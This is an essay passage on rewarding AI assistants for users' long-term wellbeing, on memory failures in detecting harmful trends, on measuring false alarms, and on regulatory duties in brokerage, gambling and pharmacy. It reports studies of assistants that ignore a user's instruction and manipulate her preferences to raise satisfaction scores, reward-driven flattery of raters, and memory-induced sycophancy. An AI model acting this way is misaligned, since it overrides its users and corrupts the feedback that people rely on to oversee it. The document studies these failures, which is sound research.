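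### From videos to replies

Developers usually train assistants on a signal with the same weakness as a click. Raters compare two possible replies and choose the better one, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works well for code or summaries, where a person can judge the result at once, but badly for advice about someone's life. The above-average approval for conversations that risked disempowering people suggests that users' own ratings have the same bias. The pull towards short-term approval may be stronger for AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the designers of the companion XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement, and suggests this as one possible cause of harmful traits. Another possible cause is a habit of designing for what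 people want now over what they want to want, like handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit.

Let A₁ be the user's approval just after the first reply, A₂ the approval after the second, and so on up to the last reply, n. Let B be the user's wellbeing some months later. The two ways of rewarding an assistant are then:

reward for each reply = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

reward for later wellbeing = B

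Suppose Ana gives 8 points to a comforting answer about her partner and 6 to a kind suggestion that she can leave the question until morning. Over 100 nights, comfort totals 800 points and the suggestion 600, so training on the first formula favours comfort, regardless of how it affects her. If her wellbeing after six months would be 5 with comfort and 7 with the suggestion, training on the second formula favours the suggestion. These numbers are invented, but Anderson and colleagues use nearly the same case. Their user repeatedly asks about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant replies each time that the other person is probably just busy. Over weeks, these replies can delay an honest look at the relationship.

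The second formula is much harder to use. One number covers a hundred replies and also depends on Ana's job, health and partner, so it gives little information about which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues propose three substitutes, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty. The second trains another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole series of conversations and prefers those that end with less regret. They report no results for any of the three, and researchers would first have to check that the feature scores predict anything that matters, since a reply could score well for helping Ana tolerate uncertainty and still be the hundredth about the same text message.

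Anderson and colleagues ask developers to train and test at least one mode for long-term wellbeing and offer it alongside the ordinary assistant. Users would choose whether to turn it on, could ask it to carry out tasks, think with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. Critics object that following people up for months invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that the measurements should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-run effects. They also reject the idea that better menus and reminders would be enough, since a model trained for approval would continue to counteract them. That seems right, but their own proposal may also suffer from the low use seen with screen-time tools, because the people who would gain most from a mode that challenges them may be the least likely to switch it on.

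### A system that changes what people want

The main objection to rewarding an assistant for a user's later wellbeing is that the assistant may change the standards by which the user judges that wellbeing. Developers usually measure it by asking the user, so the problem would remain even if measurement were cheap. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her health worries earns a higher score than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her instruction and supports her fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

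A recommender system can have an incentive to manipulate users without any intention to do so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them after exposure. The first exposure scores −100 because he judges it by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 because he judges it by his new ones. The total reaches +100 after three exposures and keeps rising, so a system that adds up his satisfaction over a long enough period does best by changing his preferences.

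Shortening the period over which a system is optimized does not reliably help. It rules out forms of influence that take many steps and makes others less worthwhile, but it also hides harms that appear slowly, as with clickbait. Even a system optimized for one reply at a time can benefit from distorting raters' judgement. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters them or hides its weak points can win the comparison.

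Which version of a person should the assistant serve, then? Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. Applied to Ben, they look like this:

| Whose judgement the reward uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ben's at each moment | The agent gains by making him easier to please |
| Ben's at the end | The same, and his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ben's at the start | The agent holds him to views he might have outgrown |
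| Ben's as it would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help him do better than that, and may still influence him badly |
| Ben's at each moment, provided the agent leaves his wants to develop as they would have without it | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Ben's about the next step only | Slow harm goes uncounted, and some influence still pays |
| One version of Ben that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
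| Every possible Ben, all of whom must find the result at least as good as having no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

If a developer measured things that do not depend on Ben's opinion, such as his sleep or his savings, an agent could not raise its scores by talking him out of his worries. But the developer would then have decided that sleep matters more than hot food after a late shift, which is the seventh answer in another form. Ruling out all influence would not help either, because an assistant that changed no preferences could not help Ana to worry less.

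Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple cases and do not estimate how often a real assistant would behave like Alice's. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. Their objection applies most strongly to maximising later satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues use surveys more modestly, to check another signal, and this approach carries over to assistants. A developer could ask users months later how they are doing, compare the answers with what they said they wanted at the start, and keep both out of the training reward. The assistant would then gain nothing directly from changing Ben's mind. The incentive would return if the developer released whichever version got the happiest answers, so the release decision would also have to take into account the comparison with what users first said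 they wanted.

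## How an assistant can detect a harmful trend

By asking users months later how they are doing, a developer could learn that its assistant harms people, but that would be too late to help Ben this spring. His agent can detect the trend while it is happening only if each order leaves a record, the memory stores it in a usable form, the system looks up the records at the right moment, and the model draws the right conclusion from them.

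### What storage leaves out

A household agent has better records to start from than a companion does, because every order leaves a receipt with a date, time and price, while a companion has only what Ana types. Mitchell and colleagues note that a user who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it, so a night without a question could mean that Ana slept well or that she lay awake without her phone.

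Memory systems condense what they store and may lose small words that matter. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements to store that differed only in the verb. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may not last, while "I work at Corvida" suggests a settled one. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model's note changed the first statement to "works" and left the second unchanged. The opposite never happened. The memory systems mem0, Graphiti and Letta made the same change. In one set of tests, mem0 also deleted "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104, although it usually kept dates.

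When an assistant's notes omit that something is temporary, they can hide a harmful trend or make one appear where there is none. Suppose Ben says in March that he is working nights at the moment, and his agent stores "Ben works nights". The note explains his midnight meals in March, but it will still seem to explain them in October, long after he has gone back to working days. If Ana says she is sleeping badly this week, the note "sleeps badly" makes a temporary problem look like a lasting one. Telling the models to preserve tense helped some of them and made others worse. In an exploratory test, notes that kept the user's own words also preserved the distinction between temporary and lasting conditions. Keeping those words seems the simplest remedy, though it means storing more of what people say.

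A note such as "often orders food late" contains no number, so it can't show whether the habit is growing. Keeping the full log may not help if a language model has to do the counting. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested this by asking how many times an action had occurred by a certain step in an AI agent's log. The right answer was usually a few dozen. A model that read the whole log answered 78.9% of one set of questions correctly and 3.7% of another, while a simple counting program scored 100% and 94.4%. A household agent should therefore use ordinary code to count Ben's orders and give the model the result.

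Some systems write separate notes for safety. OpenAI uses a specially trained model to write ChatGPT's safety summaries. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Dedicated notes can evidently stay relevant, but counting events over time, such as a user's suppers, would require exact facts.

### What the system looks up

Many systems search their memory for whatever resembles the current request. A request for a curry resembles earlier requests for curry, but not a remark about heartburn or an overdue bill. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to choose the right memories. It tested 18 models for two faults by giving them a short list of saved memories followed by a new question. In "leakage", a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another. In "memory-induced sycophancy",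 the model endorses a belief it remembers the user holding when the question calls for an objective answer. The median model failed on 53% of the leakage cases and almost 98% of the sycophancy cases, but on only 16.5% of a third set, in which a good answer needed the memories.

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail and counted either fault if it appeared in any of three replies. They also tested a remedy, which was to give the model only memories that closely resembled the question. Average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Misuse fell largely because the model no longer received its memories. Letting a second model choose the memories kept more of the helpful ones but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

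To detect a harmful trend, an assistant has to connect memories about different subjects, which a strict memory filter would prevent. Carl's agent, for example, must connect a remark about heavy bags with a request to book a dentist. Pulipaka and colleagues don't count a relevant connection as leakage, but training a model simply to keep subjects apart would make Carl's trend harder to detect.

Retrieving the right records may not be enough to detect a trend. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory systems on 835 facts from the histories of 20 users, asking about the current state of a fact, an earlier state, and how it had changed. Late in a long history, the best scores were 45.4% on current states, 50.9% on earlier states and 19.8% on changes. When systems failed, the evidence had been available about ten times as often as it had been missing. Most of the systems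 passed their evidence to the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so a stronger model would probably make better use of it. But the three models that read the whole history directly did no better on old changes, scoring at most 11%.

### What the model concludes

Memory can make a trend harder to see. If a companion has told Ana several times that low weeks pass, it may treat those replies as evidence that her sixth low week in a row will pass too. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this fault among 36 ways memories can mislead a model. In one of its examples, a user who has woken up heavy and unmotivated for about six weeks asks whether to continue with self-care. The assistant suggests small daily wins and another week or two of tracking. In another, someone with recurring breathlessness asks for a rule for when to see a doctor, and the assistant advises watching familiar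 episodes at home for 24 hours. Each episode that ends well makes the next look safer, even if the episodes are getting worse.

Xie and colleagues gave nine models a mixture of sound and misleading memories and asked three related questions in turn, storing each reply as a new memory. GPT-5 gave unsafe advice in 49% of cases in the first round. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the rate rose to 73% in the second round and 78% in the third. Without that feedback, the rate was 67% in the second round and 59% in the third. So a user who prefers reassurance can gradually fill the assistant's memory with reasons not to worry.

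The researchers planted the misleading entries, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so these rates do not describe current assistants. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and correct its own memories reduced its first-round rate from 67% to 19%.

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) more ambitiously try to infer why people do what they do. They compare a system that retrieves only recent or similar events to a detective who examines only the last few events or the evidence that shares a keyword. Their software recorded people's screens for at least four days and wrote down what each person did. It then grouped each day's observations by possible motive, and grouped those motives across days. One observation could support several motives. The software connected one man's checking of Instagram likes, coding rankings and other people's salaries, and inferred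 that he judged himself by outside measures. The same method might connect Carl's shopping, phone calls and appointments.

Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an older one that mainly recorded facts and habits. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new system's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, and the older system's scored −0.37. For accuracy, the new system scored 1.30 and the older one 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants judged the accuracy themselves, and people can find an explanation of their own motives convincing even when it is wrong.

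The system's errors resemble the false alarms a harm detector would make. The system generated a statement that cooking with friends was getting in the way of one participant's research. He agreed that the two competed for time but didn't agree that this was bad, though the statement briefly made him wonder whether he had a problem. Another participant found several statements skewed because the software had data on her only from spring break.

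### A running total of Ben's orders

Ben's agent can detect a rise without any theory of his motives. Suppose that three late orders a week is normal for him. The agent keeps a running total, S, to which it adds each week's orders and from which it subtracts three, never letting the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + orders − 3)

It raises an alarm when S reaches 6.

| Week | Orders | Calculation | S |
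|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 + 5 − 3 | 6 (alarm) |

No week stands out, and an alarm set for more than seven orders in a week would never go off. The running total sets off an alarm in week five because it adds up the small excesses. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, and factories use it to catch machines that have slipped slightly out of adjustment. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a summer of few orders could push it low enough to hide a rise in the autumn.

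These settings can also raise false alarms by chance. If Ben's habits never changed and he placed orders independently of one another, averaging three a week (a Poisson distribution), an agent that reset the total after each alarm would still raise one about every 20 weeks. Subtracting four each week instead of three would lengthen that interval to about 129 weeks. But it would also delay the alarm from week five to week nine if Ben's orders rose as in the table and then stayed at five a week.

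Someone also has to decide what counts as normal. If the agent recalculates Ben's baseline from the previous month, a slow rise becomes part of the baseline and the total hardly changes. If it uses an average for the whole population, it will flag people who have always eaten late and are happy to. A period that Ben considers typical might be a better baseline. For Carl, the agent would need to count something else, perhaps the kinds of task he has handed over, though that would not show whether he still goes for walks.

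### Why most flags could be wrong

A rise in orders is not yet a harm, and few users may be on a harmful course. Suppose that 3% of users are, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results are:

| | On a harmful course | Not on one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| All users | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

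Only 240 of the 725 flags, about one in three, are right. The detector is fairly accurate, but the harmless group is so large that the 5% of it flagged by mistake outnumber the 80% of the harmful group flagged correctly. If only 1% of users were on a harmful course, about one flag in seven would be right. Whether the assistant should say anything to the user at these odds depends partly on how much harm a mistaken remark would do.

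Reducing false alarms helps most. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users instead of 5% and still caught 80% of the others, 71% of its flags would be right. But a stricter detector usually misses more people or takes longer to flag them, as Ben's running total does. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each monthly check wrongly flagged 5% of harmless users and the errors were independent, 46% of harmless users would be flagged at least once within a year.

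An assistant can also look for several signs at once, as gambling operators do to find customers in trouble. Suppose a second check is just as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated. If the assistant acts only on users flagged by both checks, it is right about 192 of 216 users, or 89%, but it now misses 108 of the 300 people on a harmful course. The errors are probably related, though. A new night shift changes when Ben eats, when he sleeps and what he spends, so all three signs may have the same innocent cause.

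An agent may have no record of that cause. Ben's cooker may have broken, or a friend may be staying with him. He may be ordering for a neighbour who cannot leave the house, or his son may be home from university and using the same account. He may only have moved his orders from another app, without changing what he eats. Ana's therapist may have asked her to write down her doubts every evening. Missing records can also hide a harmful trend. If Ben switched to another app, his agent would see an apparent improvement.

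### Testing with simulated users

To measure misses and false alarms, testers need histories with known outcomes. Few real ones exist, so many tests use simulated users, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did in their audit of 810 conversations. They paired each of five vulnerabilities with each of six aims, such as playing down symptoms, and a judge model scored every reply on 13 kinds of risk. Over a conversation, the level of concern stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Simulated users without a vulnerability received less concerning replies, so the judge did not mark every emotional conversation as risky.

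Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the original conversation, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges. Detecting a change for the worse early may therefore be useful even if all the assistant does is improve its next reply.

The audit also suggests that disagreement among experts limits how accurate any detector can appear. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between a clinician and the judge model was 0.49, so the model did about as well as a second clinician. But if experts disagree this much about a single exchange, they are unlikely to agree closely about six months of exchanges. The audit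 tested models without memory of earlier conversations, and Weilnhammer and colleagues warn against using its scores to predict what will happen to an individual.

Ten exchanges are also too few to reveal slow harm. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in conversations with simulated children and other users, covering 12,960 simulated days of individual use. Short tests underestimated the risk, and the estimate became stable only after 140 turns. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which uses 1,300 simulated settings at four conversation lengths, likewise found more risk in longer conversations. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the Replika app itself, using simulated users with problems such as eating disorders. Replika frequently mirrored or normalised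 unsafe content. Testing the finished app has the advantage of including any memory and safeguards the company has added to the model.

### Scoring replies, conversations and people

The detector in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reads only the assistant's replies and does not judge the user. It looks for eight behaviours, including claims to have emotions, suggestions that the assistant could replace human relationships, and pleas for the user to stay for the assistant's sake. A classifier that needs little compute picks out likely cases, and a language model checks them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the detector's findings were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

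Akpinar and colleagues say that a single detection is not evidence of harm. A cluster of detections is more informative. In a collection of conversations linked to delusions, after a reply that showed one of the behaviours, the same behaviour was roughly four to seven times more likely in the next reply than its overall rate would suggest. The detector flagged 14.9% of replies in that collection and 1.5% in a broad sample of chatbot conversations. It was less reliable on Replika conversations, where about 76% of its detections were right. The researchers suspect that role-play is part of the reason.

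This method suits a companion that fosters attachment, but it would probably miss Ana's case. A companion that tells her every night that her partner is probably tired doesn't claim to have feelings or ask for loyalty, so all 200 replies could pass on all eight counts.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues for judging the whole course of a dialogue, including when warning signs first appear, how they build, and whether a safety response lasts. Checking only for an unsafe final reply is like offering help with drinking only to people who already have jaundice. Even a better reading of the text would not be enough, because two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin would ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and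 how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to health records. An assistant could ask Ana some of these questions directly, though she may find it hard to judge how the conversations are affecting her.

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence over long periods:

| Method | What it can show | What limits it |
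|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether a feature of the assistant caused a change | People drop out, behave differently when researchers watch them, and usually take part for only weeks |
| Records of ordinary use | How large numbers of people behave in their own lives | Outside events may explain a change, companies hold most of the data, and chats reveal private matters |
| Simulated users | Harmful courses to which no researcher could ethically expose people | Long simulations drift into unrealistic events, characters become stereotypes, and unfamiliar harms do not appear |

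They recommend combining the methods because a simulation can suggest what to look for, records can show whether it occurs, and a trial can test whether the assistant causes it. They also propose taking measurements from conversations over time and looking for the point where a change speeds up. Clinical researchers use similar mathematics for symptoms that reinforce one another. For Ana, these measurements might include how often she asks, how soon she asks again and how certain she sounds. A model could estimate some psychological scores from her messages, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations that need further validation.

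They would eventually use these measures to train assistants as well. But an assistant rewarded for lower distress in Ana's messages could succeed by making her less willing to mention distress, and the detector would record this as an improvement.

### The same request after different histories

A fair test would keep the final request the same and change only what came before it. Suppose Ben asks for a curry at midnight after one of these histories:

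| Earlier history | Right result |
|---|---|
| Three orders a week for a year | No flag |
| A rise from three to six a week, with remarks about poor sleep and an overdrawn account | Flag |
| The same rise, after he said that he now works nights and has stopped buying canteen meals | No flag |
| A rise to six a week, followed by two months back at three | No flag |
| Nine orders in one week while friends were staying | No flag |

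Request-by-request assessment would give the same result every time, so it could not pass. The running total would catch the second history but also flag the third and fifth, and it would probably have raised an alarm during the fourth. Testers should report misses and false alarms separately, because an assistant could avoid all misses by flagging every user. They should also record detection separately from what the assistant said to Ben, since it might notice the trend and have good reason not to mention it.

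Testers should run the test on the finished product, with the sessions dated weeks apart, so that it can expose failures in the product's real memory. If the assistant fails, they can locate the problem by rerunning the last session with an accurate count and the relevant remarks supplied to the model. If the model then gets the right result, the trend was lost in storage or retrieval. Otherwise, the model's reasoning was at fault. Long and colleagues used a similar check to distinguish evidence the model lacked from evidence it had but didn't use.

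A test overstates how often a detector's flags are correct if harmful histories are more common in the test than among real users. If half the histories in a test were harmful, a detector that catches 80% of harmful histories and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would be right in 94% of its flags. Among real users, with 3% on a harmful course, the same detector would be right in 33%. The 86% that Akpinar and colleagues report has the same limitation, because they chose test data with many examples of the behaviours. A test also needs many harmless histories. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 3% would raise the share of correct flags among real users from 33% to 45%, but in a test with only 100 harmless histories, the improvement would be two fewer errors, which could easily be due to chance.

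OpenAI has done part of such a test. It tried its safety summaries on high-risk scenarios, then also compared ordinary chats with and without them and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. This suggests that the summaries didn't make everyday answers worse, but it doesn't show how often they flagged someone who was fine.

The writer of an invented history decides that Ben's rise is harmful. With real users, researchers would have to follow the people a detector flagged and a sample of those it did not, and find out months later how they slept, what they had spent and whether they minded.

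## Existing duties to judge a series of transactions

Some businesses already have to look at a customer's transactions together, because regulators found that checking them one at a time missed serious harm. Regulators therefore had to decide when the duty begins, what to count and what a business must do about the result.

| Who must look | What starts the duty | What they examine | What they must do |
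|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers | Recommending trades | How often the account turns over and what the trading costs | Avoid recommending an excessive series |
| Online gambling operators in Britain | A new account | Seven kinds of sign, including spending, time and behaviour | Act on the signs, then check whether it helped |
| US pharmacists | A prescription for a controlled drug | Doses, prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping drugs | Refuse a prescription without a legitimate medical purpose |
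| Companion companies in New York and California | A long session or talk of suicide | Hours of continuous use and what the user says | Give reminders and refer people to crisis services |

### Too many reasonable trades

A broker who earns a commission on each trade can profit from frequent trading while it drains the customer's account. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has had a written rule against this since 2010. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-18* (2020) gives the current wording, which requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades, "even if suitable when viewed in isolation", is not excessive for the customer. FINRA calls this duty quantitative suitability.

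Since 30 June 2020, a stricter rule has covered ordinary retail customers, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest. Its text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the whole series of transactions to be in the customer's best interest and bars the broker from putting its own interest first. FINRA's rule still covers other customers, such as pension funds.

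FINRA uses two main measures:

turnover rate = total purchases ÷ average amount invested

cost-to-equity ratio = commissions and other expenses ÷ average value of the customer's own money in the account

Suppose a retired teacher has an average of $50,000 invested, none of it borrowed. Each month her broker recommends selling half of it and buying something else. Each swap costs her $900 and has a decent argument behind it.

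| | One swap | Twelve swaps in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Turnover rate | 0.5 | 6 |
| Costs | $900 | $10,800 |
| Cost-to-equity ratio | 1.8% | 21.6% |

The account would have to gain 21.6% in the year before she made any money. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018), a turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, so her broker would need to justify the trades.

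These figures are guides, and whether trading is excessive can also depend on the customer's aims and means. One decision found a turnover rate of 3.21 and a ratio of 8.7% excessive for customers who wanted to invest conservatively. Another accepted a turnover rate of 9.6 because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford to lose. FINRA also treats repeated selling and rebuying over short periods as a strong sign of excessive trading, and this pattern can be enough to prove a case without either figure.

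Until 2020, FINRA also had to prove that the broker controlled the account, either formally or because the customer routinely followed advice they couldn't evaluate. Customers in effect had to admit that they did not understand their investments. FINRA dropped this requirement because it shielded unscrupulous brokers, and argued that proof of a recommendation was enough to show who was responsible. A customer can therefore understand and approve every trade without releasing the broker from the duty. Ben's agent relies on a similar approval when it asks him to confirm each order.

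But the duty depends on the firm making a recommendation. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, if a customer gets advice from one firm and trades through another, whether the rule covers the second firm depends on whether it recommended the trade. By analogy, an agent that only places the orders Ben thinks of would have no such duty. An agent that asks at 11 p.m. whether he would like his usual curry might have one, especially if its maker earns money from the sale.

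There is less evidence on how well the rule protects customers. FINRA says firms with good tools and training may detect excessive trading early and prevent losses, but it doesn't estimate how much loss this prevents. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* still lists excessive series of recommended trades among brokers' failings, so the rule evidently hasn't ended the practice, though the practice might be more common without it.

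### Signs of harm from gambling

Even if it never recommends a bet, an online gambling operator in Britain must identify customers who may be coming to harm, act to reduce the harm, and evaluate whether the action worked. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) sets out the regulator's requirements, most of which took effect in September 2022. Monitoring starts when the customer opens the account, and the Commission warns operators not to overlook signs of harm while they wait for a pattern to emerge.

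Operators must use at least seven kinds of sign: how much a customer spends, how the spending changes, how long the customer gambles, behaviour such as chasing losses, what the customer tells the operator, how the customer uses tools such as spending limits, and account problems such as failed deposits. Some would be easy to misread. For example, the Commission counts a limit "so high as to be meaningless" as a warning, even though setting a limit looks careful.

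The operator's response must match the strength of the signs of harm. It might begin with a message about the customer's spending, then telephone, then require the customer to set a limit. If that fails, it can set the limit itself or impose a break, and then close the account. It may skip the early steps if the danger is clear. When the signs are strong, it must stop sending marketing and bonus offers and have an automated system act promptly. A member of staff must review each automated decision, and the customer must be able to contest it.

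The Commission also requires an operator to check that the number of customers it contacts is at least in line with the published rate of problem gambling for its kind of product. This makes it harder to run a detector that rarely raises an alarm. But meeting this requirement doesn't show that the operator contacted the right people, since it could reach the same number by picking customers at random.

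Before the current rules, gambling operators fell well short of this standard. *Patterns of Play* (2022), by the British social research institute NatCen, analysed accounts at seven operators over the year from July 2018. About 10% of online gamblers may have been experiencing harm, according to a national survey, but the operators contacted only 3.9% of account-holders about their gambling, usually by email. Among those who spent more than £2,000 in the year, they contacted just over a third and telephoned 0.8%. Gambling usually fell substantially after a call, but NatCen could not tell whether the call was the cause or whether customers had moved to another site.

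This duty is hard to carry out partly because operators depend financially on the customers they most need to check. NatCen's technical report *Patterns of Play* (2023) found that the top 10% of customers by amount staked brought in 79% of operators' revenue. Harm is also uncommon even among heavy gamblers. NatCen cites research in which only 7–12% of people who exceeded recommended limits had experienced harm, so if an operator flagged everyone above those limits, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

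Recent penalties suggest that some companies still give big customers the benefit of the doubt. *Betfred to pay £900,000 following gambling harm prevention failures* (Evans, 2026) reports on a settlement by Betfred's online business. *Rank's Grosvenor Casinos to Pay £5m Over Money Laundering and Safer Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that staff at the Grosvenor casinos treated wealth or a winning streak as a reason for lighter checks. Wealth is a plausible innocent explanation for heavy spending, much as a night shift is for Ben's suppers, but a customer who can afford the losses may still not be in control of them.

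The Gambling Commission now plans to give operators better evidence by having credit agencies tell them whether their highest spenders are in financial difficulty (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). High-spending customers are two to four times as likely as other consumers to have a debt management plan. Once the scheme is fully in place, net deposits of more than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days will trigger an assessment for customers aged 25 or over.

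The longer period matters for cumulative harm because someone who deposits £35 a day never comes near the daily threshold but reaches £3,150 in 90 days. However, the first stage will use only a 24-hour threshold, £5,000 for most customers, so it will detect binges but miss slow losses. The Commission had not set a starting date when it announced the plan in July 2026.

In *Financial risk assessments update*, Rhodes (2026), the Commission's director of major policy projects, says that in the early stages the Commission will take no enforcement action against an operator that fails to act on an assessment, provided the operator meets its existing duties. Operators had worried that the Commission would expect too much action, and customers who dislike intrusive checks may move to illegal sites. Rhodes also says that operators will see the credit data only for high spenders, because it is sensitive,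 and may not use it commercially.

### Telephoning the biggest losers

The best evidence that a company can help by pointing out a pattern comes from a randomised trial with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, reported in *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020). The researchers formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex, with similar ages and losses, from the 0.5% of customers who had lost most in the previous year. They randomly assigned one person in each group to a telephone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. The average loss in 2016 was 88,197 kroner, a little over $10,000.

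The caller told customers plainly that they were among those who had lost the most. Customers estimated their losses for the year, and the caller asked whether they wanted to hear the real figure. The caller also explained how to set a limit or take a break, and helped anyone who wanted to. The staff had trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter gave similar information and asked similar questions.

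The researchers measured theoretical loss, the amount staked multiplied by the share the game keeps on average, to remove the effect of luck. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports the results over a year. The first figures, for twelve weeks, come from a later Dutch study, *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*.

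| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

People who had just had an unusually expensive year would probably spend somewhat less the next year anyway, which may explain why losses fell in the group that was not contacted. Compared with that group, the single six-minute call reduced losses by a further 23 percentage points over the year, and the letter by 6.

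The yearly percentages cover only the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both reached the right people. Staff completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to call, and those who answer may be more open to change than those who don't. When the researchers included everyone, the call and the letter still did better than no contact, so this selection alone does not explain the result.

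The trial measured gambling, not harm, so nobody knows how many of the customers who lost the most were in trouble, or whether the calls improved their finances, sleep or marriages. Norsk Tipping had nearly 80% of Norway's regulated market, so its records missed some gambling elsewhere. The call may also work better for some customers than others. At the end of the call, staff judged 58% of the heavy casino players ready to change their habits, compared with 26% of the heavy lottery players. For the heavy lottery players, the letter worked about as well as the call.

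More than 93% of the customers were still with the company a year later, so fear of driving people away is a weak reason to stay silent. Lost revenue is a stronger reason, because a successful call reduces how much the best customers spend. A state-owned company may accept that loss more readily than a private one. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, on a similar programme in Sweden, notes that few such studies exist and that other researchers need to repeat the Norwegian one.

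### When acting on a pattern hurts the patient

In the United States, pharmacists share prescribers' responsibility for making sure that prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs have a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist may not be able to tell from a single prescription that the patient got the same drug from another doctor last week. States therefore run prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that show which controlled drugs a patient has received. Many states require prescribers to check the database in at least some cases, and some require pharmacists to do so.

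The warning signs include several prescribers or pharmacies, early refills, a high total dose, and an opioid taken together with a sedative. Each can have an innocent explanation. A cancer patient, for example, may need a high dose and may have prescriptions from a surgeon, an oncologist and an emergency doctor.

*Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses*, a 2018 review of 17 studies by Fink and colleagues, found low-strength evidence that the databases reduced overdose deaths. But three of the six studies that examined heroin found more heroin overdoses after a programme began. Some patients who could no longer get prescriptions may have turned to illegal drugs, although the illegal market was also changing in those years.

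A patient can also come to harm when a doctor cuts the dose in response to a worrying record. In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (2021), Agnoli and colleagues followed 113,618 patients on stable, higher doses of opioids. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal events per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others. Some of this difference may exist because doctors reduced the dose for patients who were already in more danger. Still, doctors can't assume that a lower dose is always safer for a patient who depends on the drug.

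In its 2022 opioid guideline, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises clinicians not to dismiss patients because of what the database shows. A doctor who dismisses a patient loses the chance to treat the patient's pain or any addiction. An assistant that simply refused to answer Ana's question about her partner could make a similar mistake.

### Rules for companion chatbots

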